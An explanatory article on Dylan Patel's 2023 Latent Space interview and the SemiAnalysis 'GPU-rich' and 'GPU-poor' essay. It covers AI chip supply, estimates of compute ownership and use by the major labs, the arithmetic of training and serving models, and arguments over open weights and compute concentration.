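# Dylan Patel on Latent Space: "The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors" (2023)

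## The episode, the essay behind it and the terms they use

Latent Space's *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors* is a podcast interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. The audio came out on 17 November 2023, and a longer video followed on 5 December. Patel argues that the supply of AI chips and who holds them largely determine which laboratories can build the strongest models. He had made the same argument that August in an essay that divided AI organisations into the "GPU-rich" and the "GPU-poor". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips that Nvidia, the dominant maker, first sold for video games and now sells mainly for AI. The labels spread fast, and by November a start-up called Fal had put them on hats, one of each of which sat on the table during the recording.

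Alessio Fanelli, a partner at the venture capital firm Decibel, and swyx (the pen name of Shawn Wang, founder of the company Smol AI) host the show. swyx used to cover chip companies for the hedge fund Balyasny, when, as he recalls, the sector mostly followed the mobile phone sales cycle. The hosts set up the recording at about four hours' notice because Patel had just landed in San Francisco, and the conversation sounds improvised. Patel does sums aloud, warns that he is about to get them wrong, and offers several numbers as guesses. His chip counts rest on his firm's research, but he infers the size of OpenAI's models from the outside, mostly from how quickly they respond, and admits that he could be very wrong.

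### Patel and his firm

Patel has no degree in semiconductors. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he traces his interest to a broken Xbox that he repaired as a child. At 12 he was moderating hardware forums, and he later spent two years as a quantitative analyst at a small risk firm. He told Latent Space that he had consulted for the chip industry since 2017. He said on the podcast that he started the blog in November 2021, but in the Sequoia interview he said he started it on his 24th birthday, in 2020. The later date may be when the blog became a regular newsletter.

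The newsletter is part of a business that also sells consulting and data. In The Inside View's *Dylan Patel on the Deep Learning Supply Chain* (2023), Patel said that his business was consulting and that the newsletter was fun. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator Industry Model*, one of its data products, gives quarterly estimates of how many AI chips of each type ship and at what average price. Its buyers include chip companies, large investors and hyperscalers, the biggest operators of data centres, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By 2026 Patel had about 90 staff, SemiAnalysis said the newsletter had more than 318,000 subscribers, and The Information (2026) reported that the firm expected over $100 million in revenue that year.

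Patel has a stake in his own argument. If chip counts decide the AI race, they are worth a lot of money, and he sells them, in some cases to the companies he ranks. But those customers would notice if the counts were badly wrong, and he does publish things that powerful firms dislike. He told The Information that Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events after he published some of what it planned to discuss at a conference. In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised a SemiAnalysis benchmark on stage, and several days later Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's Rubin chips.

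### Two cuts of one conversation

The audio runs for 53 minutes and has a transcript on the show's page. The video runs for 67 minutes. Most of the extra time goes to fuller versions of the same answers, including a long digression on Apple, but the video also has a short exchange on AI safety that the audio lacks. Patel ends the video by predicting that listeners will take those remarks badly. The video omits an exchange from the audio in which swyx asks Patel whether people in Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, fear that China will seize the island.

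The published conversation hardly touches on export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, though people often describe the episode as a discussion of them. Patel says that the US could shut down China's chip industry but won't, and that China could do the same to America's. He then explains why nobody could rebuild the supply chain inside the US in a few years. He and his colleagues wrote about the controls separately. SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2023) lists a post called "Wafer Wars" on the latest restrictions and another on the chips that Nvidia designed to get round them.

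### Chips, FLOPs, memory

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with input text. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does huge numbers of these operations at the same time. Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023 was the H100, the successor to the A100. Google designs its own, the TPU, with help from the networking company Broadcom.

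One such arithmetic step is a FLOP, a floating-point operation. The term can be confusing because people in the industry use "FLOPS" both for the total number of steps that went into training a model and for the number of steps a chip can do in a second. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion a second, and an H100 about a thousand trillion. "Compute" is a looser word for the capacity to do this arithmetic.

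Training sets the parameters. Developers feed text through the model, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to respond to users. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each token.

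That is why memory matters as much as arithmetic. AI chips store the parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read it at 3.35 terabytes a second. The arithmetic units sit idle when the memory is too slow, and a model too large for one chip's memory has to be split across several. Making more AI chips therefore takes more HBM as well as more processors, and a shortage of either delays the finished product.

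### "Google Gemini Eats The World"

*Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) takes its title from "MEENA Eats The World", a memo by Noam Shazeer that circulated inside Google several years earlier. Shazeer was one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google had just built a chatbot model called Meena, with 1.7 times the capacity of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 8.5 times the training data. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so Meena took more than 14 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Shazeer predicted that language models would come to dominate the computing done in the world's data centres, but Google's decision-makers mostly ignored the memo. A few months after Meena, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had more than 65 times as many parameters as Meena, and Google lost its lead.

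Patel and Nishball thought that Google had now learned the lesson. In the essay of 28 August 2023, they forecast that it would exceed the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, by a factor of five before the end of the year, and that its building programme would allow a factor of 20 by the end of 2024. Google was to do this with Gemini, a model it had not yet released. (A copy of the essay's opening on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, *Google Gemini Eats The World*, has "100x" instead of 20, so they may have lowered the second figure after publication.)

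To support the forecast they drew a chart of the advanced chips that each company would add per quarter. Their assumptions favor OpenAI over Google. They assume that OpenAI's stock of GPUs quadruples over two years, and for Google they count only one new chip, the TPUv5, leaving out its older TPUs, its GPUs and a smaller version of the TPUv5 meant largely for inference. If Google still comes out far ahead under these assumptions, the finding about chips is fairly robust. The essay leaves open whether Google was willing to release strong models at all. SemiAnalysis has since expressed much stronger doubts about Google. In *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking*, it says that Google's laboratory, DeepMind, is no longer at the frontier, and blames departing staff and poor allocation of compute.

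The passage that made the essay famous is about everyone else. Patel and Nishball call access to compute "a bimodal distribution", a statistical term for data that cluster around two values. They put a handful of firms with more than 20,000 A100s or H100s in the upper group, and expected a few of these, along with several Chinese companies, to pass 100,000 by the end of 2024. They also look at chips per researcher, and name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection (a chatbot start-up), Elon Musk's X and Meta as places where one researcher could use hundreds or thousands of GPUs on a pet project. They report that Meta was using its supply of GPUs to recruit.

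The GPU-poor are start-ups and open-source researchers. Patel and Nishball accuse them of wasting their talent on work that does not matter, and call Europe's start-ups and state-backed supercomputers "completely uncompetitive". They also count three well-known companies among the GPU-poor: Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models; Databricks, which sells data software and had just paid $1.3 billion for the model-training firm MosaicML; and Together, which rents out computing power and develops open-source tools.

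These three companies want to build custom models for businesses. The argument is that to do this well, a firm needs a strong base model of its own, at most one generation behind the best, to adapt for each customer. Training such a base takes more chips than a few hundred million dollars of venture capital will buy, and the firm must pay for them before the customers arrive. Meanwhile, the customers can go to OpenAI, which lets them adapt its models, or to Nvidia, which rents out its own machines with ready-made models on them. On this account, Nvidia is both the three companies' strongest competitor and the source of almost all their compute, which is their main input.

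The mechanism is plausible whether or not the distribution is bimodal. "Bimodal" describes the shape of a whole distribution, but the free part of the essay, which most people discussed, names firms at either end without counting those between. It also mentions Cohere, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, awkward cases that were all buying chips in quantity without earning the money back. Business Insider's *The tech world is being dividing into 'GPU rich' and 'GPU poor.'* (2023) treated these as a third group.

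In their notes to the episode, the Latent Space hosts tried to quantify the "GPU poor". Hugging Face's order form for training runs stopped at 1,000 GPUs, and the largest cluster Databricks listed had eight chips of a lesser type. Together had 4,424 H100s in operation, while Meta was bringing 100,000 online. The Together figure is an actual count, but the Hugging Face and Databricks figures show only what a customer could order from a web page. They probably understate what the companies had, since Patel and Nishball wrote that thousands of H100s were on their way to these firms.

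### Reception

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X within a day or so that it was incredible that Google had got "that SemiAnalysis guy" to publish its "internal marketing/recruiting chart". He questioned where the numbers came from but did not say they were wrong. Harrison Dupré recounts in *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google’s New AI Crushes GPT-4* that Patel replied with a doctored picture of Google's chief executive force-feeding milk to Altman, and said that the data came from a Google supplier and that SemiAnalysis had drawn the chart.

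Patel's answer fits the method he later described on the podcast. Google keeps its TPU count secret, even from most of its own AI staff, so his team looks at the companies that work with it. One assembles the machines, another does testing and a third licenses part of the design. Orders placed with such firms can show how many chips are coming. Patel told the hosts that Celestica builds the machines, but he did not name the supplier behind the chart in his reply to Altman, so outsiders cannot easily check the chart.

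Other critics questioned the inference from more computing power to a better model. Business Insider's *AI bros are at war over declarations that Google's upcoming Gemini AI* (2023) quotes an X user who pointed out that five times the compute does not make a model five times better, and a Hacker News commenter who wanted to see Gemini beat GPT-4 on actual tasks first. The objection is sound against the subtitle, "Gemini Smashes GPT-4 By 5X", but weaker against the text, where the fivefold figure clearly refers to FLOPs. A Reddit user called the forecast "bold and very falsifiable", which is fair, since it gives a number and a date.

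Neither Harrison Dupré nor Business Insider quotes a reply from Hugging Face, Databricks or Together, the firms at the bottom of the ranking.

Patel told the hosts that the supply-chain research behind the essay had taken a long time, but that he wrote the text in four hours and sent it to a few people, who suggested changes. One of the changes was an addition that would really annoy the open-source community, and he included it, though he does not say which passage it is. His admission is a good reason to trust the essay's chip counts more than its scorn, especially as he also told the hosts that he wants open source to win.

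By then he had also softened his central distinction between the GPU-rich and the GPU-poor. When asked what the poor should do, he told Latent Space that the ranking was "a relative totem pole" and that everyone is GPU-poor, because models keep growing and even the owner of the largest computer will want a larger one. OpenAI looked rich compared with any start-up but poor compared with Google.

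## Who gets the chips, and what concentration means for safety

Google's lead over OpenAI depended on how many chips the factories could make and who had ordered them. Patel told Latent Space that Nvidia had a little more than half of the capacity to make high-bandwidth memory and large processor chips and to package them together. Google had about 30%, through Broadcom, and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and AMD shared the rest. He therefore thought that anyone who needed chips at scale should commit to Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, even if a rival design looked better on paper.

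### From wafer to server

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processor dies for both Nvidia and Google. It prints circuits layer by layer onto silicon discs called wafers, then cuts the wafers into dies. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed to print the finest layers. Memory makers such as SK Hynix and Samsung produce the HBM on their own wafers. TSMC mounts the die and the HBM in one package, and companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Celestica fit the packages into servers.

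In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel calculates what it takes to make enough of Nvidia's new Rubin chips for a data centre that uses a gigawatt of electrical power. The chips need about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from an older process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Together, these wafers need about 2 million passes through an EUV machine. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives roughly 590,000 passes a year, so about three and a half machines can supply a gigawatt of chips each year. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, and the finished data centre costs about $50 billion.

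Much smaller suppliers can also hold up chip production. Patel said in 2023 that every chip more advanced than 7 nanometres depends on a tool from one Austrian company with under $1 billion in revenue. The factory TSMC was building in Arizona would still get its masks (the stencils for the circuits) from Taiwan and have to ship its output back there.

### Estimating secret totals

Early in the third quarter of 2025, Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, saw from suppliers' orders that planned TPU production had risen several times within six weeks, so suddenly that Google had to explain the increase to TSMC. The firm compared the orders with data centre deals that Anthropic had signed, and Patel concluded that much of the new supply was for Anthropic, which had seen how many chips it would need before Google did. He calls this a narrative he has spun from the data himself. The orders are good evidence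 of how many chips are coming, but he has to infer who wants them and why.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, starts from revenue instead. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2024 financial year and has said that about two thirds of such revenue comes from custom processors. Epoch subtracts the roughly $1 billion that Meta spent, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google's TPUs. It then estimates a price for each type of TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the die, HBM, packaging and assembly. It estimates, for example, that a TPU v5p costs about $2,600 to make and that Google pays about $6,000 for it. Epoch divides the spending by these prices to get the number of chips.

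Patel's annual figures for Nvidia are close to the estimates from this method. He said Nvidia would sell over a million H100s in 2023 and well over 3 million GPUs in 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 890,000 H100s for 2023, or just over a million including the H800, a version for China. For 2024 they add up to about 3.8 million Nvidia GPUs, though a quarter of these were H20s, a later chip for China with about 15% of an H100's computing power.

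Patel's quarterly figures look high. He gave 400,000 to 500,000 H100s for the previous quarter and 530,000 for the current one. Epoch estimates about 320,000 and 440,000, including H800s. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Patel was partly talking about chips manufactured and Epoch works from Nvidia's revenue.

Epoch takes some of its prices from SemiAnalysis, so the two sets of figures are not fully independent. But Epoch's model can also be checked against Nvidia's own figures. Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

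Other counts are much further apart. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shipped 3.76M data center GPUs in 2023* gives a total nearly three times Epoch's for that year, probably because it includes cheaper cards that Epoch leaves out. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Nvidia shipped over 900 tons of H100s in the second quarter of 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter* converts this to more than 300,000 chips, twice Epoch's figure.

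Patel's 30% for Google is harder to check because it is a share of factory capacity, not of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. This measure ignores differences in memory and networking, so it is only a rough guide to performance. By Epoch's estimates, Google received about 2.2 million TPUs in 2024, but two thirds were the small v5e, which has a fifth of an H100's speed. Together, the TPUs came to about 730,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 3.3 million for Nvidia's GPUs.

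### Owning chips and using them

Patel told the hosts that Google would have more compute than any other company, by a large factor. He was right if this means owning chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and Meta held 2.3 million. Epoch AI also found that ownership had become more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024.

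But he was making an argument about which laboratories can build the strongest models, and for that it matters more who uses the chips. Here Google's lead disappears. These are the estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Lab | Median | 90% interval | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
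| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | A share of Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | A share of Meta's own, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. DeepMind's interval is especially wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini for business customers. The other half goes to DeepMind and other uses, such as recommendation systems.

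An owner can decide who gets its chips, but has to pay for them up front. A tenant needs only enough revenue or investment to sign the contract, so it can grow very fast. OpenAI's computing power almost quadrupled in 2024, and by the end of 2025 it was about 17 times what it had been two years earlier. Part of the increase came from faster chips, but OpenAI's electrical capacity also grew more than ninefold, to 1.9 gigawatts. The 2023 essay had allowed for only a fourfold rise over two years, which is the main reason its forecast of Google far ahead of OpenAI was wrong.

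Selling or renting out chips can also leave the owner with too few. In his 2026 interview, Patel agreed that Google had sold about a million of its TPU v7s to Anthropic, and said that people at DeepMind thought this was insane. Demand for Google's own models then jumped, and TSMC could offer Google only 5% to 10% more chips for 2026. xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

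Five of the six organisations that the 2023 essay singled out for their GPUs per researcher correspond to the five in the table. The sixth, Inflection, stopped competing for the strongest models after Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. The match between the lists is less impressive because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers these five labs for their size. It is evidence that the GPU-rich labs stayed GPU-rich, but not that they built the best models because of their GPUs.

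Among the five labs, chip count is a poor guide to results. Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute, yet Patel said in 2026 that it had been the first to reach the level of capability at which revenue takes off. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but was still spending heavily to catch up. Together, the five labs used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest probably went to recommendation systems, smaller developers and people running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

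### Continuing scarcity

The Latent Space hosts expected many new chips in 2024, but wrote in their notes that the next models would need more FLOPs than those chips could supply. Patel had said that everyone is GPU-poor, a claim that can't be tested if it means only that every lab would like more chips. A more useful version is that chips stay expensive even while supply grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

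One would expect old chips to lose value in such a market, and Patel goes through the calculation in the 2026 interview. Buying and running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, and in 2024 it rented for about $2 an hour. Each new generation from Nvidia does three or four times the work for one and a half to two times the price. For the H100 to compete, its rent should have dropped to about $1 an hour in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027.

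Instead, he had seen AI labs sign contracts of two to three years at up to $2.40. He argues that comparison with newer chips sets the price of an old chip only when buyers can get enough of the newer ones. When they can't, they will pay according to what the old chip can earn, and better models have raised that amount. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, is better and cheaper to run than GPT-4, so the same H100 produces more text of higher value. Patel concludes that an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier. The rents he quotes support a smaller claim, a rise of about a fifth since 2024, which is still remarkable for a chip two generations old. Epoch AI also reports that the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

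The demand came from growth like Anthropic's. Its annualised revenue was rising by as much as $6 billion a month when Patel gave the interview. He estimated that if this continued for ten months, serving the new customers would take about $40 billion of compute a year. At roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic would need four gigawatts more than the two to two and a half it already had, not counting any extra for research.

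A shortage favours whoever ordered first. OpenAI signed mostly five-year contracts, while Anthropic was more careful and had to look for capacity late, from providers it would previously have avoided. Nvidia also committed early to its own supplier, TSMC, with orders it could not cancel. Dwarkesh Patel cites SemiAnalysis figures that give Nvidia over 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. On that measure, its position will be stronger than in 2023.

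The scarcest part of the chain has changed several times, from packaging to electrical power and data centres, and Patel expected it to move back to the chips themselves. A data centre takes less than a year to build, while a chip factory takes two to three years. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) similarly says that memory and processor dies may become the main constraint in 2027–28. It forecasts 50 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027, about as much as the world had built up to 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis replied that 40 campuses already well under construction would deliver 24 gigawatts alone, which makes Gerstner's figure look low but doesn't establish the full 50.

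Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also expect the new supply to make AI cheaper, and they take seriously the possibility of too many data centres. That is hard to reconcile with permanent scarcity. Patel's claim describes 2026 well, but it depends on whether demand for the models keeps growing faster than the factories can expand.

In the longer term, Patel thinks ASML will set the limit on chip supply. It makes about 70 EUV machines a year and may reach a little over 100 by 2030, when the world would have about 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts of chips a year. Sam Altman has talked of adding a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of that.

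Epoch AI describes another limit. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips.

### Openness and concentration

The Latent Space hosts noted that Anthropic came out of OpenAI and asked whether people who worry about safety make things worse by founding more labs, which put more compute into AI. Patel granted that safety is important, and could imagine a chatbot posing as a girlfriend and radicalising lonely men, or helping somebody make something that seemed useful but wiped out humanity. But he objected to the leading labs' secrecy. "Security through obscurity doesn't work", he said, and if people develop models in the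 open, more of them will find out what goes wrong and perhaps how to align the models better.

That doesn't answer the hosts' question, and his later account of Anthropic suggests their worry was reasonable. Anthropic bought less compute than it could have because it feared bankruptcy, and it later paid more for capacity while OpenAI pulled ahead. A lab that held back for safety reasons would face the same penalty, which becomes harder to avoid with each additional competitor.

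In computer security, "security through obscurity" describes a system that is safe only while attackers don't know how it works. Engineers distrust such systems, partly because secrets leak and outsiders often find flaws that the makers missed. Openness has similar benefits in AI. In Sequoia's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, Patel says his firm runs the latest open-weight models every day on many kinds of chip and publishes the settings that work best. Outsiders couldn't do this with a model whose parameters, or weights, stay on the developer's servers.

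The analogy to software fails when somebody finds a flaw. A software company can send its users a patch, and most of them want to install it. A developer that has released a model's weights can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the copies, and people who want the dangerous version will keep it. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it for everyone at once.

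Earlier in the conversation, Patel gave the example of users who had found ways to make OpenAI's models explain how to produce anthrax. OpenAI used these attempts to improve the models, so it got the benefit of public testing without releasing the weights.

This objection has become stronger since 2023, when Patel said that no open model came anywhere close to GPT-3.5. By May 2026, Epoch AI was describing open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the best. If a leading model gains a dangerous capability, an open-weight model with the same capability may now follow fairly soon, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released.

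The other part of the case against Patel is that governments can regulate a few large owners of compute more easily than thousands of small ones. Five companies own most of the chips, and they keep them in buildings that are hard to hide. Epoch AI used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two of Amazon's sites for Anthropic held about a million Trainium2 chips, Amazon's own design, at the end of 2025. But outside estimates can be wrong, and Epoch AI cut its estimate of the total number of Trainium2s from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. A regulator would want the power to demand such figures, but it would need to ask only a few companies.

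It would also have to account for who is renting. A register of owners would list Colossus 1 under Musk's company even while Anthropic was using it. Ownership may not stay so concentrated, because Nvidia would rather have many customers than a few powerful ones. Huang is funding "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, and Sequoia describes this as an attempt to create a multipolar world.

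Controlling the largest chip owners also does little about models that are already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Governments can reduce the danger from a model this way only if they act before its developer releases the weights.

Patel said he hates it when a lab wants the government to regulate anyone who does things differently. His objection is reasonable because rules that suit two or three large companies may mainly keep out their competitors. If OpenAI and Anthropic used 80% of the world's AI compute, as in Epoch's illustration, a regulator would have only two companies to watch, but they would be much harder to overrule. That is a good reason to make the rules before compute becomes so concentrated, but a weaker reason to release the weights of a dangerous model, because no later rule could get them back.

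## What a given number of chips can train and serve

Patel's ranking matters only if chips lead to better models or cheaper service. He went through the calculations for both on the podcast, and they explain most of his advice to companies with few chips.

### Training

Training a model takes about six FLOPs per parameter for every token of text. Two are the multiplication and addition used to compute a prediction, and the other four are used to work backwards from the error and calculate how to adjust each parameter. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a leading open-weight model in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which required about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. A thousand H100s running at full speed could do this in under ten days.

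In practice they take much longer, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Engineers measure this with model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the useful FLOPs per second, counted by the rule above, divided by the chip's rated maximum. A lab that gets 200 of an A100's 312 teraflops (trillion FLOPs per second) has an MFU of 64%, which Patel called really good. He gave 40% to 45% as typical for H100s and expected labs to pass 50% eventually.

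That looks too optimistic. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, give 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia's GPUs, and think Google's TPUs might reach 40%. One reason is that chips of the H100's generation can't draw enough power to sustain the clock speed their rated throughput assumes. Even in tests designed to maximise throughput, they reached only about 80% of that rating.

Patel said that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 20,000 A100s for three months. At a dollar per chip per hour, that comes to about $43 million, though he also accepted $500 million as a fair "all in" figure. He mentioned data as one of the extra costs, but most of the difference is probably the cost of buying the supercomputer, which he said was slightly more than $500 million, or about $25,000 per chip. Its owner could keep using it for years after GPT-4 was finished.

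He also estimated that about 7,000 H100s could beat GPT-4 in three months, or fewer with better data and algorithms. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts GPT-4's training compute at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The estimate holds up, because 7,000 H100s could do 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in 90 days at full speed, and so would match GPT-4's compute at an MFU of 37%. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $30 million. Together, which Patel counted among the GPU-poor, could have done the run on its own 4,424 H100s in under five months if it had stopped renting them out.

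In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model roughly as capable as GPT-4. Training its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is more than Patel's estimate. Five months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reached a similar level with about a tenth of that compute.

By then the leading labs were training with far more compute. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies that Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, which would keep the same 7,000 H100s busy for more than six years. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. Patel's remark that training costs are "irrelevant" makes sense for a company with a data center of that size and millions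 of customers. A start-up has to find the $30 million before it can train a model, and that model will soon be behind the leading ones.

### Serving

Running a finished model takes only the forward step, two FLOPs per parameter per token. Here the limit is usually memory.

If Llama 2 70B stores each parameter in one byte, the chip must read 70 gigabytes to produce a single token. Patel wanted a chatbot to write about 30 tokens a second, a little faster than people read, which requires reading 2.1 terabytes a second. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can't exceed 48 tokens a second for one user, however fast it does arithmetic.

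Model bandwidth utilisation (MBU) is the rate at which the chip reads the model, divided by its rated memory bandwidth. Thirty tokens a second on one H100 would be an MBU of 63%. But the model nearly fills the chip's 80 gigabytes and each conversation also needs memory, so an operator needs two chips, and the MBU at the same speed is only 31%. Patel called that a really bad result. He thought operators should reach at least 60%, while Hugging Face's software reached about 15% in some set-ups.

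He used the same calculation in reverse to guess the undisclosed size of GPT-3.5. He started with the time it takes per token, assumed which chips it runs on and at what MBU, and calculated that the chips read 40 to 50 billion parameters each time. He thought the whole model was larger than GPT-3's 175 billion because it used only some of its parameters for each token.

An operator can serve many users each time the chip reads the model by processing their requests in a batch. With one-byte parameters, an H100 does about 2,000 trillion FLOPs a second and reads 3.35 trillion parameters, so it can do about 600 FLOPs for each parameter it reads. One request needs only two, so arithmetic becomes the limit at about 300 requests (Patel, doing the sum aloud, said 256). He called it "ridiculously dumb" to serve one request at a time on an H100, which leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity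 idle.

Batching saves less in practice, because the chip must also read each conversation's stored context, which users can't share. Larger batches also make each user wait longer. In a hypothetical example Patel gave Sequoia Capital in 2026, the same hardware might serve either 100 users at 10 tokens a second each or one user at 250. The lone user gets answers 25 times as fast but has to pay four times as much per token.

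In 2023 Patel expected the imbalance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth to get worse. He thought Nvidia's next chip, the H200, would help a little, but that FLOPs would grow faster than bandwidth from the Blackwell generation on. He was right about the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. But Blackwell didn't follow his prediction. At the same 16-bit precision, a B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100 and reads memory about 2.4 times as fast. The much larger gains Nvidia advertises come from using 4-bit numbers, which also take up less memory. With Rubin, the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth rises at 8 bits and falls at 16.

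### What the GPU-poor should do

A phone or laptop has one user, so it can't fill a batch, and its memory is slow. Patel put a phone at about 50 gigabytes a second and a laptop at a couple of hundred. Dividing by the size of the model gives these ceilings for one user, in tokens per second at one byte per parameter:

| Device | 70 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Phone (50 GB/s) | 0.7, if it fitted | 7 |
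| Laptop (200 GB/s) | 3, if it fitted | 29 |
| H100 (3,350 GB/s) | 48 | 479 |

Patel thought small teams should work on this problem. Google would want to keep its best models in its own data centres, or at most on its own phones, while many people would prefer a model that doesn't send their data to a trillion-dollar company. The research also needs few chips.

His main example was speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, so it reads its parameters once instead of once per token. The system keeps the draft up to the first mistake, corrects that token and starts again. If it keeps three tokens per draft on average, it runs up to three times as fast, and with the right acceptance rule the output is as good as the large model's own. The extra checking uses computing capacity that would otherwise be idle, so the method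 works best for one user and helps little with a full batch. Medusa, which Together helped to develop, replaces the separate small model with added parts in the large one that predict several tokens ahead. Patel thought its developers had needed only one server with eight GPUs.

In their August essay, Patel and Nishball had also recommended better tests, clean training sets of over 10 trillion tokens, and sparse models, which need less bandwidth because they use only some of their parameters for each token. They objected to people fitting models onto gaming GPUs with too little memory, or training small models to imitate large ones and rank higher on leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy. On the podcast, Patel added that start-ups could compete on distribution or sell products OpenAI would never offer, such as image generators for pornography.

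Patel gave the French start-up Mistral as his example of success on a modest budget. The hosts, Fanelli and swyx, attributed its strong small model to better data. Patel noted that Mistral was already scaling up, so it may be a better example of how to stop being GPU-poor.

Patel was less fair to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular job. He thought fine-tuning small models was a waste of time unless they were going to run on a device. He argued that people who boasted that a tuned model with 7 billion parameters nearly matched GPT-3.5 could have tuned GPT-3.5 itself, which large batches made cheap to run. But although batching lets many requests share each read of the parameters, each token still needs two FLOPs for every parameter in use. In a full batch, a model with 7 billion parameters therefore costs about a tenth as much to run as one with 70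 billion, which is a good reason for a company that sorts millions of similar documents to tune the small one.

Demand for fine-tuning has been high since 2023. Patel said in 2026 that Tinker, a service from the start-up Thinking Machines for customising open-weight models, had reached a few hundred million dollars in annualised revenue within about six months. He also said that most of the leading labs' revenue still came from their best model, even when they raised its price. This supports his preference for large models.

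### Rival chips

Several start-ups had tried to get around the memory limit by putting more memory on the processor itself. This memory, SRAM, is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space per byte. Graphcore's chips held hundreds of megabytes of it, with slow memory outside. Cerebras made each chip from an entire wafer, which gave it about 40 gigabytes. Patel agreed that this was the better design for models that fit in on-chip memory, but models had outgrown it, and Nvidia's bet on fast external memory had succeeded. Llama 2 70B, for example, needs two of Cerebras's wafers.

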